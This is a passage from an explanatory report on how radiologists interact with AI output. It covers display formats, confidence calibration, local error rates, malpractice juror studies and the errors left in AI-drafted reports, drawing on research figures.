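The team therefore had to review 1.8 scans for each missed diagnosis it found, and about three scans every two months. Assuming ten minutes a scan, the reviews would have taken less than eight hours over two and a half years, or about 18 minutes for each miss. The check found only one miss per 4,295 scans overall, so the argument for it depends on how little time it takes and how much a missed clot or bleed can harm a patient.

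The workload was light because the check covered only output that nobody had viewed. It did not correct reports in which a radiologist had viewed a correct alert and wrongly dismissed it. Northwell Health's experts also reviewed PE alerts that readers had overruled, and confirmed one clot for every seven reviews. The extra work is probably worthwhile, since a wrongly rejected alert harms the patient as much as an unread one. Neither check can catch a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed.

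A hospital could go further and hide the output until the radiologist signs. She would then read every scan independently, but every false alert would contradict a correct negative report. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 CTPA scans contain a clot and that an unaided radiologist misses 12 of them, or 8%, the rate among radiologists who read without software in one of the PE studies. Using two of the operating points that Aidoc published for its PE software, and assuming that she makes no false diagnoses and that the software is no worse at finding the clots she misses, the results would be:

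| Software setting | Missed clots found | False alerts to review | Reviews per missed clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 12 | 113 | About 10 |
| Most specific | 10 | 15 | About 2.5 |

Moving to the most sensitive setting would add about 100 reviews and find one or two more clots. A threshold that suits alerts shown before the reading may therefore be too low for a check afterwards. The clots a radiologist misses are also likely to be small ones, which are hardest for software to detect. If so, finding each one would take more reviews.

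The biggest drawback of checking after signing is delay. In *Cross-Check QA*, staff corrected the report and told the treating doctors within 24 hours of signing in 85% of the cases. That could still help many patients with a PE, but a patient with an undetected brain bleed might have received a blood thinner or a clot-dissolving drug in the meantime. For an LVO, a correction the next day may come too late to save much brain tissue. An automatic warning when the radiologist tries to sign would avoid most of this delay, but it would also interrupt her for every false alert she had rightly ignored, unless the hospital set the threshold high enough to make such warnings rare.

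## What the screen shows and what the record keeps

How an AI result appears on the screen determines how much of it the radiologist can check, whether she sees it before or after her own reading.

| On the screen | What the reader can check | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A label, such as "Abnormal" | Whether it matches her own reading | Which part of the scan led to it |
| A box or outline | Whether the marked spot looks like disease | Whether the unmarked areas are clear |
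| A heat map | Roughly which regions influenced the result | Why they did |
| A similar past case | Whether her patient's scan looks like it | Whether the likeness matters for the diagnosis |
| A confidence score | Whether the result was clear-cut or borderline | How often results with that score are right, unless someone has measured it |
| The tool's local error rate | How often its alerts, or its negative results, are wrong at her hospital | Whether this one is wrong |

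When the software finds nothing, it usually has nothing to mark on the image. Boxes and heat maps therefore help a radiologist question a false alert, but only a score or an error rate helps her judge whether the software has missed something.

### Labels and boxes

In an experiment published in 2023, researchers in Rhode Island used a sham AI, whose results they had chosen themselves, to compare a label alone with a label plus a box. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, deciding each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, the word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of the image, and an experimenter also read it aloud. The sham AI labelled 78 X-rays correctly, but it labelled 8 healthy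 patients "Abnormal" and 4 patients with cancer "Normal".

In one of the three sessions with AI, the radiologists believed that nobody would keep the AI's result, while in the other two they believed it would stay in the patient's file. In the last session, each "Abnormal" image also had a box around the suspicious region. One radiologist guessed that the experiment was about his or her own behaviour, so the analysis covers only the other five.

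| Session | Cancers missed when the label was wrongly "Normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the label was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same X-rays) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Label, result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Label, result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Label and box, result kept | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels misled the radiologists badly in every session. Unexpectedly, the boxes seemed to help most on X-rays that had no box. The four cancers labelled "Normal" looked the same in every session with AI, yet radiologists missed fewer of them when the positive cases had boxes. The researchers suggest that boxes save effort on the positive cases and leave more attention for the rest. Radiologists may also have become warier of the software in general after seeing boxes around healthy tissue, mistakes that a label alone would have hidden.

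The session with boxes always came last, however, after the radiologists had seen each X-ray three times. There were also only 20 readings per session, from five readers and four cancers, so the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three readings. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the experiment needs repeating with more cases and with the sessions in random order.

Adding more to the display doesn't reliably help. In *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass*, Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) had ten radiologists read 140 chest X-rays without AI and with three versions of the same product's output. The accuracy measure below is the chance that a reader rates an X-ray with a nodule or mass as more suspicious than a normal one.

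| Display | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 |
| Text | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 |

Only the plain text made a significant difference compared with no AI. But eight of the ten radiologists preferred the fullest display, so a hospital that lets its staff choose the one they like may end up with a worse display. The time limit may partly explain the result, because Tang and colleagues allowed 25 seconds per X-ray, which left little time to take in a score and an overlay. Radiologists who set their own pace could do better with the extra information.

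Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, compared ways of displaying the same AI marks. Five trainees read 249 emergency department chest X-rays with three displays in random order: an outline and a number, a coloured heat map, and both together. Their sensitivity was 68.2% with outlines, 70.3% with heat maps and 71.5% with both, while specificity stayed at about 89%. The difference in sensitivity between outlines and the combined display is equivalent to about five of the 162 abnormal X-rays.

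The software alone had a sensitivity of 84.6%, so the trainees must have rejected many correct marks no matter how the screen displayed them. Its specificity was only 70.1%, which gave them some reason to be sceptical. The heat map's colours may have added to the problem. It showed low scores in blue and high ones in red, and Hong and colleagues warn that readers may ignore the blue marks even though a low score from this software doesn't reliably mean a low probability of disease.

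### What a heat map can and can't explain

A box marks what the software has found. A heat map is an attempt to show how the software got there. One common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the result. The later layers of a neural network turn the scan into a stack of small grids, each recording where a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if the values in a grid rose slightly, and averages this over the grid to get its weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

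heat map = positive part of (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ)

Here, A₁ to Aₙ are the grids and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. Finally, the program stretches the result over the scan as a colour overlay. Because the grids are much coarser than the scan, the colours cover a rough area and don't trace the edge of a lesion.

A radiologist can use the heat-map overlay to rule out some alerts quickly, as with the desktop preview of brain-bleed alerts. But if a thin bleed lies next to a calcium deposit, the overlay may cover both, and she can't tell which one raised the score. She also can't learn much from the overlay when the software has missed a bleed, since no region raised the score enough to trigger an alert.

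Developers have seldom checked whether such overlays improve decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (2026) reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods and found few tests with readers. It warns that an explanation may only make the output more persuasive.

### Two experiments on explanations

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and other US institutions tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians in 2022 and published the results in 2024. Of these, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most were still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the advice but didn't record a first answer.

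Half of the study's design concerned the explanation shown with the advice. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the region that supposedly supported the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's. Radiologists on the research team had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand to resemble those of a good AI.

| | Box on the patient's X-ray | Typical X-ray for comparison |
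|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right, but the difference when it was wrong could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean that boxes produce more correct diagnoses overall if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. Most of the gain came from two of the eight cases. When the advice was right, correct diagnoses rose from 46% to 64% for a rib fracture and from 80% to 97% for a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. A box shows where this patient's rib is broken, which a typical picture of a broken rib can't.

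The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly a physician's final diagnosis aligned with the advice or departed from it. Boxes raised simple trust by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers describe this as relying on the advice without verifying it, and warn that boxes could make wrong advice more dangerous.

The measure can't quite show that physicians stopped checking, because a physician who spends ten seconds inspecting a box before agreeing gets the same score as one who spends those ten seconds on something else. Comparing two X-rays also takes longer than looking at one box, so physicians may have agreed faster simply because the check was shorter. If they had stopped checking, we would expect clearly lower accuracy when the advice was wrong. The experiment didn't find that, but it included only two cases with wrong advice per physician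 and may have been too small to detect a drop.

Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan got a more hopeful result in 2026, in the experiment where they shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they read every mammogram without AI, then with the AI's ratings, and finally with the ratings and Grad-CAM heat maps.

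| Share of readings in which a wrong rating misled the radiologist | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| AI shown second | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

The least experienced readers improved the most, with the rate falling from 41.7% to 20.0% when the AI came first. The most experienced readers still made errors in about one in six altered cases with the heat maps. These comparisons are uncertain, though, because each experience group had only two people.

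After statistical adjustment, the heat maps' effect was smaller than the raw halving. With heat maps, the adjusted odds of being misled were 0.56 times as high when the AI came first and 0.61 times as high when it came second. Applied to the starting rates, those ratios would lower both to about 24%, a cut of roughly a third.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Everyone in the American experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation. The Milan experiment compared heat maps with no explanation. Any explanation may help readers catch errors, and a box may also lead them to agree with the AI faster than a typical X-ray does.

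But the Milan result is open to doubt because the heat maps always came in the third session. By then, readers had seen every mammogram twice and had worked through a session with an AI that was wrong on nearly a third of cases, so some may have learned to distrust it. The earlier Rhode Island experiment had the same weakness. The American researchers, by contrast, assigned the type of explanation at random.

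The American experiment's 429 readings with wrong advice came from 220 physicians, while the 360 in each Milan session with AI came from six. One or two unusually careful radiologists could therefore have produced much of the improvement in Milan.

The way the researchers created the errors could matter even more. In the American experiment, radiologists drew a plausible box for each wrong diagnosis. In Milan, the researchers changed the rating after the network had produced it. If they left the heat map alone, a mammogram could have a more suspicious rating while its heat map still reflected the original one, and readers could have spotted the mismatch. A real error doesn't produce this mismatch, because the rating and the heat map come from the same faulty calculation. In that case, the Milan result would overstate how well heat maps expose mistakes in a working hospital.

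Even so, the task was close to ordinary breast screening work, where disputes more often involve a mistaken category than a completely wrong diagnosis. A stronger test would use a detector's own errors and let half the readers start with the heat maps. For now, there is better evidence that boxes help readers use correct output than that heat maps protect them from wrong output.

### When a confidence score helps a reader doubt

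A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the finding is present, so about 80% of scans that score 0.8 should contain it. Neural networks often produce scores between 0 and 1 that aren't calibrated. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* gives the example of a program that looks for lymphoma in dogs, and warns against assuming that an output of 0.8 means an 80% chance of cancer.

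To measure the mismatch, researchers sort results into bands by score. In each band they compare the average score with the share of results that were correct, then average the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of results in the band) × |average score − share correct|

The error varies widely between programs. It was 0.041 for *MLHNet-Lung*, a research program that classifies lung CT images, so the scores were off by about 4 percentage points on average. It was 0.318 for the program in *Automated Detection and Ordinal Severity Grading of Periapical Lesions on Panoramic Radiographs*, which looks for lesions at the roots of teeth. That paper recommends using the score only to rank findings. A dentist could sensibly look at a finding scored 0.7 before one scored 0.4, but shouldn't conclude that the first has a 70% chance of being right.

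A well-calibrated score isn't necessarily useful. If 10% of scans contain a clot, a program that gave every scan a score of 0.1 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the radiologist tell which scans contain one. A score can help her doubt a wrong result only if the program gives wrong results noticeably lower confidence than right ones.

This was largely true of the lung program, whose average confidence was 0.963 when it was right and 0.475 when it was wrong. But six of its errors had a confidence above 0.70, and a reader who checked only the low scores would have accepted them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* includes a mammogram with an early cancer for which an AI would not have recalled the patient, and its uncertainty measure classed that prediction as "certain". Confident errors like these are the hardest to catch, and a score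 can make them more convincing.

Some confidence scores hardly vary. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, researchers asked three general-purpose chatbots from 2024 to look for wrist fractures in children's X-rays and rate their own confidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. These models are old, but the result shows that a confidence score on the screen may contain no information about the patient.

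Calibration can also fail when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the maker calibrates a PE detector on scans of which half contain a clot. A score of 0.8 then raises the odds of a clot from 1 to 1 before the scan to 4 to 1 after it, multiplying them by 4. Where 15% of CTPA scans contain a clot, the same result gives a probability of about 41%. For incidental PE, at a prevalence of 2.6%, it gives about 10%. A radiologist who takes the "80%" on her screen at face value will overestimate the probability of a clot, like the hospital that expected 95% of its stroke alerts to be right. The vendor or the hospital can correct the score for local prevalence, but they also need to check that it still separates scans with a clot from scans without one as well as it did before.

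*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) found that in a breast cancer task, low AI confidence scores reduced clinicians' trust in the AI and agreement with it, and made them take longer over a diagnosis. High scores carried a risk of over-reliance. Responding to low scores with more caution is appropriate if the AI makes more errors when its scores are low; otherwise, clinicians spend the extra time on the wrong patients.

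The 220 physicians also saw a confidence score between 65% and 94%. Boxes helped physicians outside radiology more than typical X-rays did, but only when the score was high. For radiologists, boxes were more helpful only when the score was low. The researchers had picked the scores at random, so a low score didn't mean the advice was more likely to be wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a score can change how people use an explanation, but not whether a trustworthy score would help them catch errors.

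Higher trust in software doesn't by itself show that a display helps physicians. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn around infected areas on MRI scans. When the screen also showed the software's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. This is an improvement if trust rose mainly for good outlines and the physicians spent the time saved on bad ones. But they may instead have become less careful with every outline, and an average trust score can't distinguish between these two explanations.

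A score could be especially useful on a scan without an alert. The product that Tang and colleagues tested displayed a score only for positive results, so readers couldn't tell a scan just below the threshold from one far below it. If every scan had a score, they could search the borderline negatives for longer. But a very low score could also make them search less on scans where the software had missed a clot completely.

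Even a well-calibrated AI score can lead a radiologist to count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did. Adding a box that marks what the software reacted to could help her see whether she had already considered it, though nobody seems to have tested a score and box together for this purpose.

### Showing the tool's local error rate

A hospital could also show the tool's record on the screen. An alert would appear with the local false discovery rate (FDR), for example "50 of the last 100 PE alerts here were false", and a negative result would appear with the local false omission rate (FOR). After their hospital withdrew its stroke software, Scaringi and colleagues proposed showing radiologists the FDR.

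No published experiment appears to have shown readers the false discovery rate (FDR) or false omission rate (FOR) and measured the effect on their decisions. Radiologists who know that half the alerts will be wrong may be less surprised by false ones and keep checking, or they may use the figure to justify dismissing an alert without looking. When the AI result is negative, showing an FOR of 1% could encourage a shorter search, even though the figure is accurate.

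These rates are also hard to measure well. For a margin of error of m either way around a rate p, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs roughly this many cases:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

To estimate an FDR near 50% to within 10 percentage points, experts would have to review about 96 alerts. The hospital with the stroke software had six alerts in a month, so it would have needed about 16 months to collect that many. To estimate an FOR near 1% to within half a percentage point, experts would have to re-read about 1,500 unflagged scans. A hospital therefore needs far fewer expert reviews to learn how often its alerts are wrong than to learn how often its negative results are wrong.

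An accurate false omission rate (FOR) can still be misread. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examined what would happen if an AI ruled out some screening mammograms. Among the 85,220 it would have ruled out, 223 women had cancer, an FOR of 0.26%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of those cancers, and counting only the 141 they had found gives a rate of 0.17%. A radiologist who sees an FOR of 0.26% might assume that a careful search would find all 223 cancers, even though radiologists had missed some of them.

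A single rate also hides differences between alerts. A tool with an FDR of 50% might be right in 80% of its high-scoring alerts and 20% of its low-scoring ones, if each group made up half of the total. A radiologist who saw only the overall figure would trust the high-scoring alerts too little and the low-scoring ones too much. It would be better to display how often the hospital's past alerts with a similar score were right, which amounts to a confidence score calibrated on its own patients. That requires enough alerts in each band of scores, so small hospitals would have to pool their results with those of similar hospitals.

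### What jurors make of the software's result

A displayed result disappears when the radiologist closes the scan, unless somebody saves it. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently record AI findings on the images in the picture archive. A patient's lawyer could later point to an alert that the radiologist overruled.

In the Rhode Island experiment, radiologists who saw a wrong "Abnormal" label sent fewer healthy patients for a CT when they thought the result would be deleted than when they thought it would be kept (80.5% against 86.0%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but amounts to only about two of 40 readings. They also missed slightly fewer of the cancers labelled "Normal" (26.7% against 33.0%), but that could be due to chance. The researchers varied which of the two sessions came first, so this comparison, unlike the one for boxes, doesn't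 depend on a fixed order. None of the radiologists could be sued over these readings, so the effect could be larger in a hospital, but that is a guess.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues then tested whether this caution made sense. In an experiment published in 2025, they asked members of the US public to judge a radiologist in an invented malpractice case. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the case and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

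| What the jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the finding | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the finding, and its FOR was 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It detected the finding | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It detected the finding, and its FDR was 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly in both cases when the AI had detected a finding he missed, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* calls an "AI penalty". When the AI had also missed the finding, the verdicts were about the same as without AI.

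Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. Jurors who learned that half of the AI's alerts were false sided with the patient 48.8% of the time instead of 72.9%, which cancelled the penalty. The changes in the cancer case went in the same direction but were much smaller. With about 136 people in each version, differences of six or seven points could be due to chance.

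The researchers think that seeing error rates reminds jurors that AI is imperfect and makes them more forgiving of human mistakes. This explains the effect of a 50% FDR well, but it is less convincing for a 1% FOR, which makes the software sound very reliable. Jurors may instead have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such a good program missed it. If so, they may have misread the figure, since a program with a low FOR can still miss a large share of bleeds.

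These were individual answers to a short written case, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion among jurors. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer would probably argue about the error rates. All five versions concerned a radiologist who had missed something, not one who had harmed a patient by following a false alert, so the experiment can't show whether agreeing with the AI carries its own legal risk.

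### How fear of blame changes the decision

Radiologists already worry about lawsuits. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. About a third of the teleradiologists who used brain-bleed software felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it.

To see how this could affect a reading, take again a radiologist who considers a miss twice as bad as a false positive and therefore recommends follow-up above a probability of about 33%. For other weights, her threshold is:

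threshold = harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a miss)

Suppose, crudely, that the harm of a miss to her is proportional to her chance of losing in court. In the brain-bleed case, a correct alert on record raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist from 56.3% to 72.9%. A miss would then be about 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, and her threshold would fall from 33% to about 28%. She would now recommend follow-up for patients whose risk is between 28% and 33%, although their scans haven't changed.

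A radiologist might believe an alert is false and still follow it, as two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would. This is a different problem from being persuaded by the software. If she is unsure, a better explanation on the screen would help, but if she is confident the alert is wrong and afraid of having overruled it on the record, she needs some protection for doing so. In the hospital's data, she would appear to agree with the AI in both cases.

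In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". He adds that the resulting caution harms patients through anxiety, extra scans and higher healthcare spending.

Disclosing error rates could relieve some of that pressure, but it has a drawback for scans without an alert. When jurors knew that the AI's false omission rate (FOR) was 1%, only 34.0% sided with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed. In the same crude calculation, a miss would be only 1.2 times as bad for the radiologist as a false positive, and her threshold would rise to about 45%. Disclosure would protect her from unfair blame, but it would also make it safer for her to accept the AI's negative result when the patient needs her to search independently.

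### What to keep

Deleting the AI's output after the reading would remove the record that radiologists fear. But it would also prevent a hospital from finding dismissed alerts that were correct, measuring its local FDR or noticing that a software update had made the tool worse. Northwell Health could correct its patients' reports only because it compared them with the software's results. A hospital could keep the output in a separate quality log instead of the patient's file, but local law would determine whether a court could still demand it.

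Keeping more information may protect the radiologist better than deleting it. An alert saved on its own looks like a clear warning that she ignored. Saving its score and the local false discovery rate (FDR) at the time would show later reviewers how strong the warning was. The log should also record the software version and threshold, when the result appeared, and whether she opened it, so that reviewers can tell an alert she rejected from one she never saw.

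A record of the radiologist's own first reading may also help. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes the later experiment with mock jurors, in which 52.9% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's alert. That is close to the 56.3% who did so in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, nobody knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI had also missed the abnormality.

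## When the AI writes the draft report or argues for a diagnosis

Triage software gives the radiologist an alert, perhaps with a box or a score. A language model, a neural network that produces text, can give her a complete draft report to edit, or a diagnosis with reasons. She then has to judge whether each sentence is true and notice what the text leaves out.

### One invented finding and one missing one

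Suppose the software drafts this report on a CTPA scan:

> There is a clot in the artery to the lower lobe of the right lung. There is a small amount of fluid around the left lung. The heart is normal in size. There are no rib fractures.

The clot is real, and the sentences about the heart and ribs are correct. But there is no fluid, and the draft doesn't mention a 9 mm nodule in the left lung that could be an early cancer.

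The invented fluid is easier to catch than the missed nodule, because the radiologist knows where to look for it. She scrolls to the base of the left lung, sees no fluid and deletes the sentence. The draft doesn't mention the nodule, so she will find it only if she searches both lungs as carefully as she would have without a draft. She may not feel the need, because the text reads like a finished report and the clot already explains the patient's symptoms.

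*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, likewise warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, tested how well 12 radiologists proofread 100 Chinese emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. Two groups of residents caught 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, but only 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. More experienced groups caught between 68.8% and 93.8% of all errors. In the paper's example of an omission, the body of the report describes a finding but the summary calls the study normal. A proofreader can spot that mismatch from the text alone, but would need the scan to spot the nodule missing from the invented draft, because the text never mentions it.

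Omissions are also common. The 2026 systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large study in which readers judged that 18.5% of an AI's unedited chest X-ray reports missed a finding and 11.3% contained a false one. The radiologists' own reports were only slightly better, at 17.8% and 9.7%.

Invented findings often do less harm. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked errors that researchers had planted in report text. They judged 71% of the invented findings they marked to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had meant every planted error to matter. Omissions made up only 9% of the errors they marked, but that figure excludes any omissions they overlooked.

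### Time saved and errors left in

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted reports in routine hospital work. Between November 2023 and April 2024, some radiologists at a 12-hospital US health system read 11,980 X-rays using drafts from a model built in-house. The researchers compared these with 11,980 X-rays that the same radiologists had read earlier. The table compares the time saved with results from three smaller studies: Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*; *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026); and *NV-Reason-CT* (2026).

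| Study | Source of the drafts | Scans | Time without a draft | Time with a draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The hospitals' own model | X-rays | 189 s | 160 s |
| Acosta and colleagues | GPT-4, imitating a reporting model | Chest CT | 573 s | 435 s |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows* | RaDialog | Chest X-rays | 114 s | 105 s (not significant) |
| *NV-Reason-CT* | NV-Reason-CT | CT | 26.3 min | 13.1 min (readers' own reports) |

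Readers differed widely, which the averages don't show. With RaDialog, one of the three radiologists wrote reports 27% faster and another took 9% longer, though the slowdown could be due to chance.

In the hospital study, using drafts saved time without a measurable loss of accuracy. Other radiologists, who did not know which reports had started as drafts, reviewed 800 reports and found no difference. Radiologists later added a correction to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without. These results are reassuring, but an error is corrected only if somebody notices it. The radiologists could also choose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts more on straightforward X-rays.

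Radiologists edited the model's drafts before signing them, making word changes equal to 31% of the length of the typical chest X-ray draft and 63% for other body parts. Some changes were probably stylistic, so these figures don't show how many medical errors the radiologists corrected.

The same model's drafts also missed some cases of pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. A separate program searched the drafts for urgent, unexpected cases and found 24 of the 33 that radiologists had reported and phoned through. The drafts for the other nine said there was no significant pneumothorax. The radiologists had described eight of these as small, suspected or uncertain, so the drafts were least reliable on the cases that an editor could also most easily miss.

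Acosta and colleagues tested whether people editing draft reports would catch planted errors. One specialist and two residents reported on 20 chest CTs, starting some reports from a draft and others from a blank normal template. Half the drafts contained one to three errors. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors in the reports that began from a draft and 0.38 in those that began from the template. That works out to 8 errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is too small to rule out that drafts cause harm. Four of its seven authors worked part-time for the company a2z Radiology AI.

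The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct. This would have drawn the readers' attention to invented findings but not to missed ones, which the draft could cover with an ordinary sentence describing the area as normal.

Real drafts may contain serious errors much less often than the drafts in the experiment. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found critical errors in 4.6% of unedited drafts by a model called MAIRA-X and in 3.0% of the original reports. At the 4.6% rate, a radiologist would see about 21 drafts without a critical error for each one that had one. That is good performance, but it gives her little reason to keep searching each scan from scratch.

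AI drafts may help junior radiologists write better reports. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026), junior radiologists who edited drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR scored 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist revised every report before it went out. In the preprint, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), at least three experts preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7% of cases, which suggests a modest improvement.

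### When the model gives its reasons

An AI's argument for a diagnosis could help a radiologist check it, but a good argument can also persuade her of a wrong diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study of this problem from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. The AI was right in 76% of cases when it used GPT-5 and in 27% when it used GPT-4o. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* adds that each reader first worked alone, then with one of the two versions, chosen at random.

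The researchers examined which factors were associated with good and bad use of the advice. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely when the factor was higher.

| Outcome | Factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and model worked together well | Model's confidence | 3.82 |
| Reader and model worked together well | Reader's expertise | 2.06 |
| Reader rejected a correct suggestion | Quality of the model's reasons | 0.79 |
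| Reader accepted a wrong suggestion | Quality of the model's reasons | 1.71 |
| Reader accepted a wrong suggestion | Reader's expertise | 0.54 |
| Reader accepted a wrong suggestion | Reader's confidence | 0.80 |

Suppose a reader rejects 30% of correct suggestions and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With the odds ratios of 0.79 and 1.71, better reasons would lower the share of correct suggestions rejected to about 25% but raise the share of wrong ones accepted to about 42%. They would then help overall only if the model was right in more than about 72% of the cases where its advice could change the result. This is a crude calculation, but it shows how the same explanation could be useful from a strong model and harmful from a weak one.

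In one case, a woman had a rare tumour of the lining of the lung. The model wrongly suggested a different tumour, a sarcoma, and gave reasons that the researchers rated 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

GPT-5 worked from descriptions that radiologists had written, while GPT-4o had to interpret the images itself. GPT-5's 76% therefore relied partly on an expert who had already found the abnormality, and the study can't show how much of the gap came from the newer model.

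When a model works from the reader's own description, the reader's mistakes affect its advice. AuntMinnie describes an experiment in which 12 doctors wrote down what they saw on 40 brain MRIs, and GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses based on what they wrote. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. If a resident describes a tumour as an abscess and the model then suggests an abscess, that is hardly a second opinion. Counting it as one would be an extreme form of the double counting that Agarwal and colleagues found.

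The form of an explanation may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and the other three each received a different kind of advice from GPT-4.

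| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

The paper argues that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors. However, the step-by-step advice was also right on one more of the 20 cases than the plain diagnosis. That adds five points for a radiologist who followed all the advice, so better advice may account for much of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups. The result doesn't contradict the Korean study, because persuasive reasons should help on average when the model is right 80% of the time.

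### Right and wrong advice outside imaging

Early research suggested that physicians made little use of a model's good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those with conventional resources scored 74%. Sánchez notes that GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial described in *AI Consilium*, physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about how to manage patients but took longer.

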